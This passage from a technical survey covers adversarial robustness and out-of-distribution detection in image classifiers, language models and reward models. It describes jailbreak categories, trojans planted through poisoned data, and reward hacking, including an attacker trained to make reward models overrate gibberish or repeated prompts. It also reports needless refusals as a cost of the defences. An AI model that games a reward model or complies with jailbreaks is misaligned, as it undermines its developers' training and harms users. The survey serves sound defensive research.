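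Outliers can also be too close to the training data, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, so outliers drawn from that collection could include CIFAR-10 classes such as cats and trucks. If cats appear as often among the outliers as in the training set, and the outlier term has a weight of 0.5, the loss on a cat is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 70%, even if the photograph is clear. Selecting the hardest outliers makes this worse, because actual cats are the hardest outliers. COBRA's filter, which discards distorted images that could still pass as normal, is one way to avoid the problem.

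In the last row of the HALO table, extending the helper term to outliers narrowed the region around each outlier where the network stays uncertain, and every result got worse. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that test images from familiar classes closely resemble the training images, while those from unfamiliar classes don't closely resemble the training outliers. A wide margin around each outlier may therefore help the detector generalise.

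### Certified limits on confidence

In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022) broke two published defences with attacks better adapted to them, and argued for provable guarantees instead.

An earlier method, GOOD, obtains a guarantee from interval bounds. It replaces each pixel value with the range of values that the attacker could give it, then carries these ranges through the network. If a pixel a can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a unit that computes 2a must be between 0.8 and 1.2. At the last layer this gives an upper bound u_ij on how far logit i can exceed logit j, and therefore a limit on confidence:

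$$p_i(x'+\delta) \le \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{-u_{ij}}} \quad\text{for all } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1 anywhere within the perturbation budget, no class can get a probability above 23% there. GOOD trains the network to lower this limit on outliers. The limit holds against any attack within the budget for each image it is computed on, including new kinds of OOD image.

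The bounds loosen with depth. If two units both compute 2a and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two as independent and gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. Such errors build up across layers, and a bound of 5 on the logit gaps would allow confidence as high as 94%. GOOD therefore works only with fairly shallow networks, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 91%, several points below that of a good ordinary network.

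ProoD, the method that Meinke and colleagues propose, applies the bounds to a small separate network. This network estimates the probability q that an image is familiar, and an ordinary classifier supplies class probabilities c:

$$p(y\mid x) = q(x)\,c(y\mid x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

If the bounds show that q stays below 0.1 for every permitted perturbation of an outlier, no class can receive a probability above 0.1 + 0.9/10, or 19%. The large classifier needs no bounds, so it can keep nearly all its accuracy. But the strength of the guarantee depends on how well the small network separates familiar from unfamiliar images. Both methods also set only an upper limit on confidence. Neither guarantee covers a perturbed image of a cat, whose label an attacker can still change.

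### Beyond the training outliers

The main objection to all training on outliers is that a network may learn to recognise only the particular outliers it was shown. Results for outlier exposure fit this objection. A network trained on CIFAR-100, with TIN597 as outliers, reached an AUROC of 99.98% on TinyImageNet, which resembles TIN597 but shares no images with it. When the test outliers came from CIFAR-10, the AUROC was only 73.6%.

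HALO's results count against part of the objection. Its outliers were ordinary photographs, yet it detected house numbers better than TRADES did (94.6% against 80.1% on clean images), so it must have learned something more general than the look of TIN597. The benefit can still disappear when the unfamiliar images are close to the training classes and are attacked. For a CIFAR-100 network facing CIFAR-10 images, HALO scored three points higher than TRADES without an attack, but lower when both sets of images were attacked (24.1% against 31.9%).

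*Robust Classification Combined with Robust out-of-Distribution Detection* (Megyeri, Hegedüs and Jelasity, 2021) studied these choices systematically, and *Applications of Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Machine Learning* (Megyeri, 2023) describes the work at length. The training outliers were tiny photographs, synthetic noise or uniform noise, and the tests included groups of CIFAR-100 classes such as furniture and aquatic mammals. The choice of outliers also affected robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was highest with tiny photographs and a uniform target for every architecture and both kinds of perturbation limit.

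Megyeri also concludes that training and detection should use the same score. If the loss pushes outliers towards a uniform output, the detector should measure distance from uniform, and if the loss acts on energy, the detector should use energy. HALO's results are consistent with this advice. HALO trains on the class probabilities, and its mean AUROC on clean images was between 89.9% and 91.1% with scores based on the probabilities or logits, but 83.2% with a score based on distances between features.

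Attacks on OOD images are most effective when they target the score that the detector uses. Megyeri therefore attacks every detector through several scores and keeps its worst result. In an invented example, a detector based on energy has an AUROC of 80% when the attack targets the top probability and 60% when it targets energy. A detector based on the top probability has 70% and 85% under the same two attacks. A test with only the first attack would favour the energy detector, even though its worst result is 60% and the other detector's is 70%.

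## Language models and reward models

A language model takes a prompt and writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Attackers alter prompts much as they alter images, and researchers have adapted adversarial training to text, although the definitions used for images only partly apply.

### Perturbations without a budget

Changing each pixel value of a cat photograph by up to 8/255 leaves it a photograph of a cat, but no similar limit on edits to text guarantees that its meaning stays the same. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a prompt, while adding several paragraphs of role play can leave the underlying request unchanged. Because tokens are discrete, an attacker also can't adjust them in small steps as PGD adjusts pixels. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would refuse if asked directly. According to *Adversarial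 Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), automatic attacks are still weaker than jailbreaks written by people, so current tests probably overestimate robustness. An attack's success is also harder to define, since a model can give many responses to one prompt and another language model usually judges whether they are harmful. *Position* (2025) argues more broadly that adversarial problems for language models are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate than earlier adversarial problems.

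Adversarial and unfamiliar inputs also overlap more in text. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may refuse a request with an optimised attack string attached but comply when the same request is in the past tense or another language. These rewordings are ordinary sentences that the safety training did not cover.

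Refusing a prompt also differs from rejecting an OOD image, because a model should refuse prompts that are harmful, not ones that are merely unfamiliar. It should answer a harmless question in a rare language and refuse a harmful request in plain English. A model that refused everything unusual would do well on jailbreak tests, so researchers also need to count refusals of harmless prompts. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation suite, scores adversarial, jailbreak and out-of-distribution robustness separately. Its out-of-distribution tests use unfamiliar wording and style, so they are closer to the foggy truck example than to the house number example.

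### Learning to ignore the wrapping

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it did to the plain one. It is largely self-supervised, because the model's own behaviour on the plain prompt supplies the target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and co-authors devised, works on the response. The original model, with weights θ₀, writes a response y to the plain prompt x, and training makes that response likely after the altered prompt x̃:

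$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

Activation consistency training (ACT) instead matches the model's activations h, the numbers it computes internally, at each token t and layer l:

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h^{\theta}_{t,l}(\tilde{x}) - h^{\theta_0}_{t,l}(x)\big\|^2$$

The average covers only the shared tokens at the end of both prompts, because matching all positions made the model's behaviour diverge. The altered prompts come from a prepared collection, and neither loss contains an inner maximisation to find the worst perturbation, so the method resembles TRADES without that search.

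One use of BCT and ACT is to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's wrong opinion. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, avoided the user's wrong answer 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose slightly with both methods.

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only training examples in which the model refused the plain request but answered the altered one. The table gives the percentage of requests answered. The harmless requests come from XSTest and WildJailbreak and were chosen because they look harmful.

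| Model and training | Harmful, ClearHarm | Harmful, WildguardTest | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
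| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

BCT nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks on one test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Milder settings produced fewer needless refusals but smaller safety gains. ACT also caused fewer needless refusals, but it improved safety much less. The XSTest figures are imprecise because they come from only 86 prompts, so ACT's eight-point drop on Flash represents just seven prompts. Training with BCT against jailbreaks may also have reduced general knowledge. Flash scored 85.4% on MMLU after this training, compared with 90.3% for the original model in the sycophancy experiments, though the two tests may not be comparable.

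The sycophancy and jailbreak results come from separately trained models. The jailbreak tests used some kinds of alteration that the model had seen in training and some that it hadn't. The reported scores combine the two, so they don't show how far the protection extends to unfamiliar kinds. No attacker adapted their attacks to the trained models.

### Training on the model's own responses

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, did use an adaptive attacker. They suspected that BCT, which fixes its target responses before training, leads a model to memorise the surface form of the training prompts. In their version the model responds to the altered prompt itself, and a frozen copy that receives the plain prompt scores each token of that response:

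$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a jailbreak leads the model to open with a word of agreement. If the model gives that word a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives it 0.01, then δ is log(0.6/0.01), about 4.1, and training makes that opening less likely. The average of δ over the model's own responses is the reverse KL divergence, the same direction that worked better for prior networks.

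Sycophantic answers fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. Their method still blocked about 99% of attacks on requests held out from training. According to the abstract, BCT blocked 87% of attacks, but according to the introduction, the attacker broke 87% of the requests, so the size of the advantage over BCT depends on which is right.

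BCT also lowered one model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 28 points, a loss the new method largely avoided. The general benchmarks cover science, mathematics and instruction following, but none measures needless refusals, so a model with a defence rate of 99% could still refuse many harmless requests.

### Hints that move, and hints that are right

A classifier can safely ignore any perturbation within the budget, but a language model can't safely ignore every hint from a user, because some hints are correct. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether consistency training preserves the influence of correct hints. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT and two other methods. One matches attention patterns, which control how much each token draws on the others. The other uses reinforcement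 learning to make the model give the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) had introduced the attention method and applied consistency training to threats beyond sycophancy and jailbreaks, such as attacks that supply the start of the model's response.

Before training, the models followed both correct and incorrect hints more than half the time on questions they got wrong without help. Training reduced both rates by about the same amount. Across the four methods, the drop for correct hints minus the drop for incorrect ones ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points. This fits the training loss, which a model minimises by ignoring the hint, whether or not the hint is correct.

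Moving the hint also made the prompt unfamiliar enough to weaken most of these defences sharply. Gupta and colleagues placed every training hint before the question. On Llama, ACT then removed 82% of the harmful influence of hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% for equally persuasive hints placed after them. The reinforcement-learning method on Llama depended much less on position. Chua and co-authors' original BCT recipe varies the hint's position during training, so this experiment may understate how well BCT generalises when used as intended.

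Gupta and colleagues also found that a few attention heads, the units that compute attention patterns, pass information from a hint to the model's answer. Resetting those heads to the values they take without a hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, whereas resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The models evidently still used this pathway after the training.

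### Attacking the activations

A developer cannot list every prompt that might cause a failure. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's internal activations instead, in the hope that many different prompts cause trouble through similar internal states. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into early layers f and later layers g:

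$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is ordinary adversarial training, except that it perturbs a hidden layer instead of the input. PGD works there because activations are continuous. Real attackers usually cannot change activations, and some perturbed states may not correspond to any real input. The perturbations are used only to train the model against failures that nobody has found yet.

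Casper and colleagues tested this with attacks they had left out of training and with trojans, hidden triggers planted in the model through poisoned training data. For an ImageNet classifier, they plotted clean accuracy against robustness to 18 held-out kinds of attack. LAT improved the area under this curve by 68% more than adversarial training on pixels did. For a text classifier, the advantage was only about 1%. In Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT removed trojans better than adversarial training on one dataset and worse on the other. Some settings of both methods strengthened the trojans, even though neither method's training data contained triggers. The experiments measured clean performance and robustness to unforeseen attacks on the same models, but did not include jailbreaks or needless refusals.

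Later work added both. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed the perturbation at a particular harmful response ỹ:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

The weight update then makes a refusal more likely and ỹ less likely under that perturbation. To preserve ordinary behaviour, the training of Llama3-8B also penalised changes to its output on harmless conversations. The full method combined LAT with perturbations of the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input.

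Attacks that supply the start of a response succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original Llama3-8B, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after the full method. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written to match the style of the harmful ones. But when Hu and colleagues retested LAT on Llama3-8B, compliance on XSTest fell from 66.0% for the original model to 44.4%, which suggests many more needless refusals.

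### Optimised attacks and natural prompts on one model

Hu and colleagues come closest to testing adversarial and unfamiliar prompts together. In their view, adversarial training finds the worst perturbation around each training prompt but covers too few prompts. Their method, distributional adversarial training, generates more of them. (They abbreviate it DAT, but it is unrelated to the energy-based method of that name.)

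The generator is a diffusion language model, which can fill in text in any order. Given a harmful response y, it can therefore write prompts that would plausibly lead to it. The training loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y,\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; \log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

where δ perturbs the token embeddings and the last term keeps the model's output on harmless conversations close to the original's. Hu and colleagues set no limit on the size of δ and restrict only the number of attack steps.

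The table gives their results for Llama3-8B, in percent. The first four columns show how often attacks succeeded, with the fourth counting all five kinds of attack. Embedding-space training uses the same inner attack without the generated prompts, and the method in the next row uses the generated prompts without the inner attack.

| Training | Optimised strings | Repeated random variations | Generated natural prompts | Any attack | XSTest compliance | MMLU |
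|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| LAT | 9 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 | 61.9 |
| Embedding-space training | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 | 64.4 |
| Both | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |

Embedding-space training stops the optimised attacks but not the natural prompts, and training on generated prompts does roughly the reverse. Only the combination handles both reasonably well, and all its figures come from the same weights. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of any attack fell from 100% to 18%. The main drawback is needless refusals, as XSTest compliance dropped from 66.0% to 46.4% on Llama and from 74.8% to 46.4% on Qwen.

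The quality of the generated prompts matters, much as the choice of outliers did for ATOM. The model resisted 78% of the natural-prompt attacks with the 16 most effective prompts for each harmful behaviour, and 39% with the 16 least effective, at the same level of compliance.

The test favours the new method, however, because the natural test prompts come from the same kind of generator as the training prompts, which makes them much more familiar to this model than to the others. Past-tense rewriting and translation, the examples that motivated the work, would give a fairer comparison, but the main tests leave them out. Hu and colleagues also prove that the gap between the risk on generated prompts and the risk on real ones is at most 2Mε, where ε measures how far the two distributions differ and M is the largest possible loss. Since the loss contains log-probabilities, which have no lower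 limit, M could be too large for the bound to give any practical assurance.

### Reward models that meet their own attackers

A reward model scores a response y to a prompt x with a single number R(x, y). It learns from pairs in which people preferred one response, y_w, to another, y_l:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)$$

Developers then train a language model to earn high scores from the reward model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This amounts to a search for responses that the reward model overrates. The search often ends in responses unlike any that people compared, where the scores are least reliable. The language model's score keeps rising while its responses get worse, which is known as reward hacking. Adversarial inputs to reward models therefore tend to be out-of-distribution too.

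Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for such responses deliberately. Their method, Adv-RM, treats disagreement between two reward models as a sign that a response is unfamiliar. It trains an attacking language model to solve

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\big[R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

R₁ is the model under attack, R₂ is the second model, and T(x) is the average score of ordinary responses to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues set the weight λ between 8 and 12 to distinguish poor responses from those on which the models merely disagree. Suppose R₁ and R₂ give one response scores of 3 and 1, and another response scores of 1 and −1. The models disagree by 2 in both cases, but the first response is probably good. With λ at 10, the objective is 3 − 10 × 1 = −7 for the first response and 1 − 10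 × (−1) = 11 for the second, so the attacker learns to produce responses like the second. When they used equal weights instead, the attack's success rate in a synthetic test fell from 92.9% to 16.4%.

Human raters confirmed that the attack works on leading reward models of the time. It succeeded on 100% of sampled pairs for Skywork's 27B model, 83% for Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for Nemotron 340B. An attack that swaps words for synonyms succeeded on 13% to 20%. One of the models gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

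To defend the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial response with an ordinary one, marked the ordinary one as preferred, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the human preference data. They then retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded. Language models trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional one. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, though it fell slightly on ordinary chat and safety. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

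These tests measure the adversarial robustness and ordinary accuracy of robustly trained reward models, but not how the models handle unfamiliar responses that weren't optimised to fool them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also notes that the retrained models were never tested against standard attacks. Resistance to Adv-RM's own attack is weak evidence of resistance to others, especially since that attack depends on two reward models disagreeing and misses any response that both overrate.

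A reward model can give a good response a low score because the response is unusual, a mistake similar to a language model wrongly refusing a request. Adv-RM could encourage this, since it labels its adversarial responses as worse without a person checking each one. RewardBench might detect some of these errors, but Bukharin and colleagues did not separately test how the model scores good responses in unfamiliar styles.

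## What comparisons across methods show

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced a method and compared it with a few other methods under conditions the inventors chose. Other studies fix the conditions and vary only the training or the detector. These studies can better show what drawbacks adversarial training has, how much a different loss helps, and how well detectors work under properly designed attacks.

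### Adversarial training and the detection of clean images

In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) tested six OOD detectors while changing the training data, the network and the unfamiliar images. Some combinations accepted more than 70% of unfamiliar inputs, and this rose to as much as 100% when those inputs were corrupted or adversarially perturbed. They then combined the detectors with robust classifiers and found a trade-off between robustness and OOD detection.

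Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured one side of that trade-off in a much larger study, *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They collected 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, including adversarial training with PGD, many kinds of image alteration, contrastive learning and modern schedules designed for high accuracy. Nobody had tuned any of these versions for OOD detection. The researchers ran 21 detectors on each one, using eight sets of unfamiliar images that ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

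The adversarially trained networks cover a range of budgets, where the budget is the largest change allowed to each pixel value on the 0–255 scale. One network went through the same procedure with a budget of zero, which makes it a good control. The table gives rounded percentages, with AUROC and FPR95 averaged over detectors and unfamiliar images.

| Training budget | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
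| 0 | 76 | 89 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 87 | 48 |
| 1 | 72 | 86 | 53 |
| 2 | 69 | 83 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 80 | 65 |
| 8 | 55 | 71 | 73 |

A small budget lowers the average detector's AUROC only slightly, but a budget of 8 lowers it by 18 points. The result is close to the 71.9% that TRADES reached on CIFAR-10 in the tests of HALO, so the drop isn't limited to ImageNet.

One possible explanation is that the robust networks misclassify more of the familiar images, and detectors confuse misclassified images with unfamiliar ones. AUROC is an average over familiar images, so it splits exactly by whether the network labels them correctly:

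$$\mathrm{AUROC} = a\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

where a is the accuracy. For the maximum softmax probability, Krumpl and colleagues report averages of 90.7% on correctly labelled images and 67.7% on misclassified ones. If those two figures stayed fixed while accuracy fell from 76% to 55%, AUROC would fall only from about 85% to 80%. The calculation is rough, since it applies averages over all the networks to two particular ones, but it suggests that lower accuracy explains only part of the loss.

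A comparison within the study also suggests that adversarial training harms detection in some way besides making the classifier less accurate. A network trained on stylised images, whose textures had been replaced, had an accuracy of 60% and an AUROC of 85%. The adversarially trained network with a budget of 4 was more accurate, at 64%, but its AUROC was 80%. Krumpl and colleagues point out that adversarial training compresses the gaps between logits, which would hurt any score that relies on confidence. In their results, detection by the maximum probability worsened steeply as accuracy fell below the ordinary network's, while detection by distances between features worsened less.

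All these detectors work on an already trained network, without training on outliers. HALO's outlier terms recovered most of the drop on CIFAR-10, so the table shows the drop from adversarial training alone, not a limit on what a robust network can achieve. Krumpl and colleagues also ran no attacks, so their study can't show whether the network with an AUROC of 71% keeps more of it under attack than the one with 89%.

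### Accuracy as a guide to detection

Earlier studies had reported that more accurate classifiers also detect unfamiliar images better. Krumpl and colleagues found that this held only up to 76.2% accuracy, the level of the ordinary ResNet-50. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level, −0.08 above it, and 0.04 over all the networks.

They describe the pattern as a rise followed by a fall. The rise comes mainly from the adversarially trained networks, so it may reflect adversarial training more than accuracy. A correlation of −0.08 is very weak, however small its p-value. It is safer to conclude that accuracy stops being informative. Two of the more accurate networks illustrate this: AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of an image, had 78% accuracy and an AUROC of 90%, while CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, had 79% accuracy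 and an AUROC of only 80%.

Self-supervised pre-training did not help here either. Networks pre-trained with SimCLRv2, DINO and SwAV, with a classifier added afterwards, had AUROCs of 88%, 87% and 84%, and a contrastive method that uses class labels reached 79%, all below the control's 89%. A contrastive loss therefore does not automatically improve a detector added later. This is consistent with the gains from CSI, which uses a detection score built for the purpose.

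The choice of detector matters as much as the training recipe. Krumpl and colleagues attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the kind of unfamiliar image and 21% to the pairing of network and detector, far more than to either the network or the detector alone. Several of the strongest detectors, such as SCALE and ReAct, adjust unusually large activations and work best on the ordinary network on which people usually develop detectors. A detector that performs best on ordinary networks may therefore be a poor choice for a robust one.

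### Four losses and no attack

Many of the methods in earlier sections replace or extend the cross-entropy loss. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) studied how much the choice of loss affects OOD detection without adversarial attacks. They trained a ResNet-18 five times per dataset with each of four losses and tested the trained networks on OpenOOD, a public benchmark with fixed sets of near-OOD and far-OOD images.

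Triplet loss compares an image a with another of the same class, p, and one of a different class, n:

$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; D(a,p) - D(a,n) + 1\big)$$

D is the squared distance between features. If D is 0.4 between two cats and 1.1 between the first cat and a truck, the loss is 0.3, and it reaches zero once the distance to the truck rises to 1.4. Prototype loss gives every class a central point and uses an image's closeness to that point as the logit. A further term pulls images towards the centre of their own class. Average precision loss ranks the images in a batch by their score for each class, and it falls as members of the class move up the ranking. If the two cats in a batch rank first and third for "cat", the precisions at those places are 1 and 2/3, and the loss is one minus their average, or 0.17.

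Each cell gives accuracy, near-OOD AUROC and far-OOD AUROC, in percent. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.0 / 88.2 / 91.0 | 77.1 / 80.9 / 80.5 | 86.7 / 83.5 / 91.2 |
| Prototype | 95.1 / 87.9 / 91.3 | 78.2 / 80.0 / 79.9 | 86.1 / 80.8 / 89.7 |
| Average precision | 94.9 / 88.8 / 92.3 | 77.2 / 79.3 / 77.7 | 86.7 / 82.5 / 90.5 |
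| Triplet | 93.6 / 88.9 / 92.3 | 69.0 / 77.0 / 80.5 | 68.1 / 74.4 / 84.7 |

The largest gain over cross-entropy is 1.4 points of AUROC, from average precision loss on far-OOD images with CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-200, cross-entropy is best at detecting both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Triplet loss does well with ten classes but loses more than 18 points of accuracy with 200, probably because informative triplets become harder to find.

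These comparisons vary the score as well as the loss. The triplet network used the distance to the nearest training image, while the other three used the class probabilities, so cross-entropy might have done better or worse with a distance score. Genç and colleagues also used separate validation images to choose between two scores for cross-entropy and prototype loss, but not for the other two losses.

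By design, the comparison excludes objectives that need special image alterations or other extra components. This limits the conclusion but is useful, because all four losses learn from the same labelled photographs and differ only in how they arrange them. Rotation prediction, CSI and outlier exposure also train the network on additional images, such as a truck turned sideways or a photograph of a sofa, and their reported gains are several times larger. The additional images probably matter more than the formula, but a proper test would have to vary the two separately under one protocol.

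### Attacks that follow the OOD score

As with the mild attack on OSDN, an attack that raises the classification loss can make an unfamiliar image easier to reject. A proper test of a detector has to follow the gradient of its OOD score instead. If S is a score that is high for familiar images, PGD becomes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} \pm \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x S(x^{t})\big)\right)$$

with a plus sign for an unfamiliar image that should pass as familiar, and a minus sign for a familiar image that should look strange.

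In 2022, Stanislav Fort used such attacks on some of the strongest detectors of the time, which relied on large pre-trained networks. Small perturbations moved images across the threshold in both directions, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one. In the same year, Azizmalayeri and colleagues, who proposed ATD, retested detectors that had been presented as robust. They ran PGD through the whole detector with perturbations of up to 8/255, and almost all of the defences did worse than random guessing. Earlier evaluations had used smaller perturbations or weaker attacks.

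The comparison tables in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) show how quickly detection fails under attack. The researchers ran 40 steps of PGD against detectors attached to ordinary ResNet-18 networks, using the OpenOOD image sets. Each cell below gives AUROC in percent for CIFAR-10, first with the familiar images attacked and then with the unfamiliar ones attacked.

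| Detector | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 68.4 / 57.8 | 48.7 / 25.1 | 27.9 / 3.8 |
| Energy | 72.3 / 55.2 | 51.2 / 22.9 | 20.8 / 3.2 |
| fDBD | 76.2 / 69.5 | 58.9 / 43.5 | 35.5 / 17.9 |
| PRO with fDBD | 82.7 / 74.9 | 72.4 / 47.6 | 54.1 / 19.6 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 81.0 / 81.0 | 74.3 / 74.6 | 59.1 / 58.8 |

Without an attack, Genç and colleagues' cross-entropy networks scored about 88% and 91% on the near and far parts of the same benchmark. Under an attack of 8/255, AUROC is 3.8% and FPR95 is 99.99%. An AUROC this low means that the detector nearly always rates an attacked image of a house number as more familiar than a clean photograph of a cat.

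The fDBD detector estimates how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes. PRO adds a test-time search for a perturbation that lowers each input's score, on the assumption that unfamiliar images lose confidence more easily. This adds nearly 19 points at 8/255 when the attacker has lowered the scores of familiar images, but less than two when the attacker has raised the scores of unfamiliar ones. With CIFAR-100 and a budget of 4/255, PRO made fDBD slightly worse against the second attack. Reporting only the first attack would therefore be very misleading about PRO.

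### Smoothing the score

ROSS, the method that Stoica and colleagues propose, avoids choosing a direction. It adds random noise to an image 25 times, computes the score of each noisy copy and takes the median, S_med. It also computes σ_med, the median distance of the scores from that median, as a measure of instability. Kopetzki and colleagues had already found that median smoothing helped Dirichlet models. ROSS adds a bonus for stable scores:

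$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\, S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right)$$

S₉₅ is the threshold that 95% of familiar images exceed, and λ is 0.05. In an invented example, the threshold is 0.6 and two images both have a median score of 0.9. If σ_med is 0.01 for the first and 0.05 for the second, their final scores are 2.4 and 1.2. An image with a median of 0.5 is below the threshold, so its score stays at 0.5 however stable it is. Without the threshold, the bonus for stability would make some far-OOD images look familiar, because their scores are low but very steady.

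ROSS needs no retraining, and with the copies processed in parallel it took only about 1.2 times as long as the basic detector. But its robustness comes with worse performance on clean images. Using GEN, a score based on entropy, Stoica and colleagues measured a clean AUROC of 91.2% with weak noise and 84.7% at the noise level they recommend. When the unfamiliar images were attacked at 8/255, AUROC was 18.9% with weak noise and 54.3% at the recommended level. They describe the clean loss as minimal, but it is more than six points.

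The table also reports an easier test for ROSS than for the basic detectors. The attacks on ROSS followed the gradient of its underlying score, fDBD, rather than that of the ROSS score, which includes the noise, the median and the bonus. Stoica and colleagues argue that the underlying score gives a cleaner gradient. They also ran a small adaptive attack on ROSS itself, averaging gradients over five noisy copies with a budget of 4/255. This attack was weaker than the ordinary one, leaving AUROC about three points higher.

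That result may mean that ROSS is hard to attack, or only that this attack was poorly optimised, so the ROSS figures are best read as upper bounds on its robustness, and they are still low. At 8/255, ROSS with fDBD accepts 82% of attacked unfamiliar images when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, and on CIFAR-100 every detector in the comparison falls below 50% AUROC.

### Several kinds of anomaly in one test

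*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret et al., 2023) introduced BROAD, a benchmark that tests detectors on five kinds of anomaly: unknown classes, adversarial perturbations, synthetic images, corruptions, and photographs that show several classes at once. Detectors that excelled on unknown classes were inconsistent on the other four, and none did well on all five. The team got more consistent results by fitting a statistical model to the scores of several detectors, which suggests that different anomalies affect a network's output in different ways.

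BROAD requires the detector to flag a perturbed image of a cat as abnormal, whereas unified robustness requires the label "cat". A network successfully trained to withstand attacks could therefore score badly on that part of BROAD.

### Why published figures cannot be ranked

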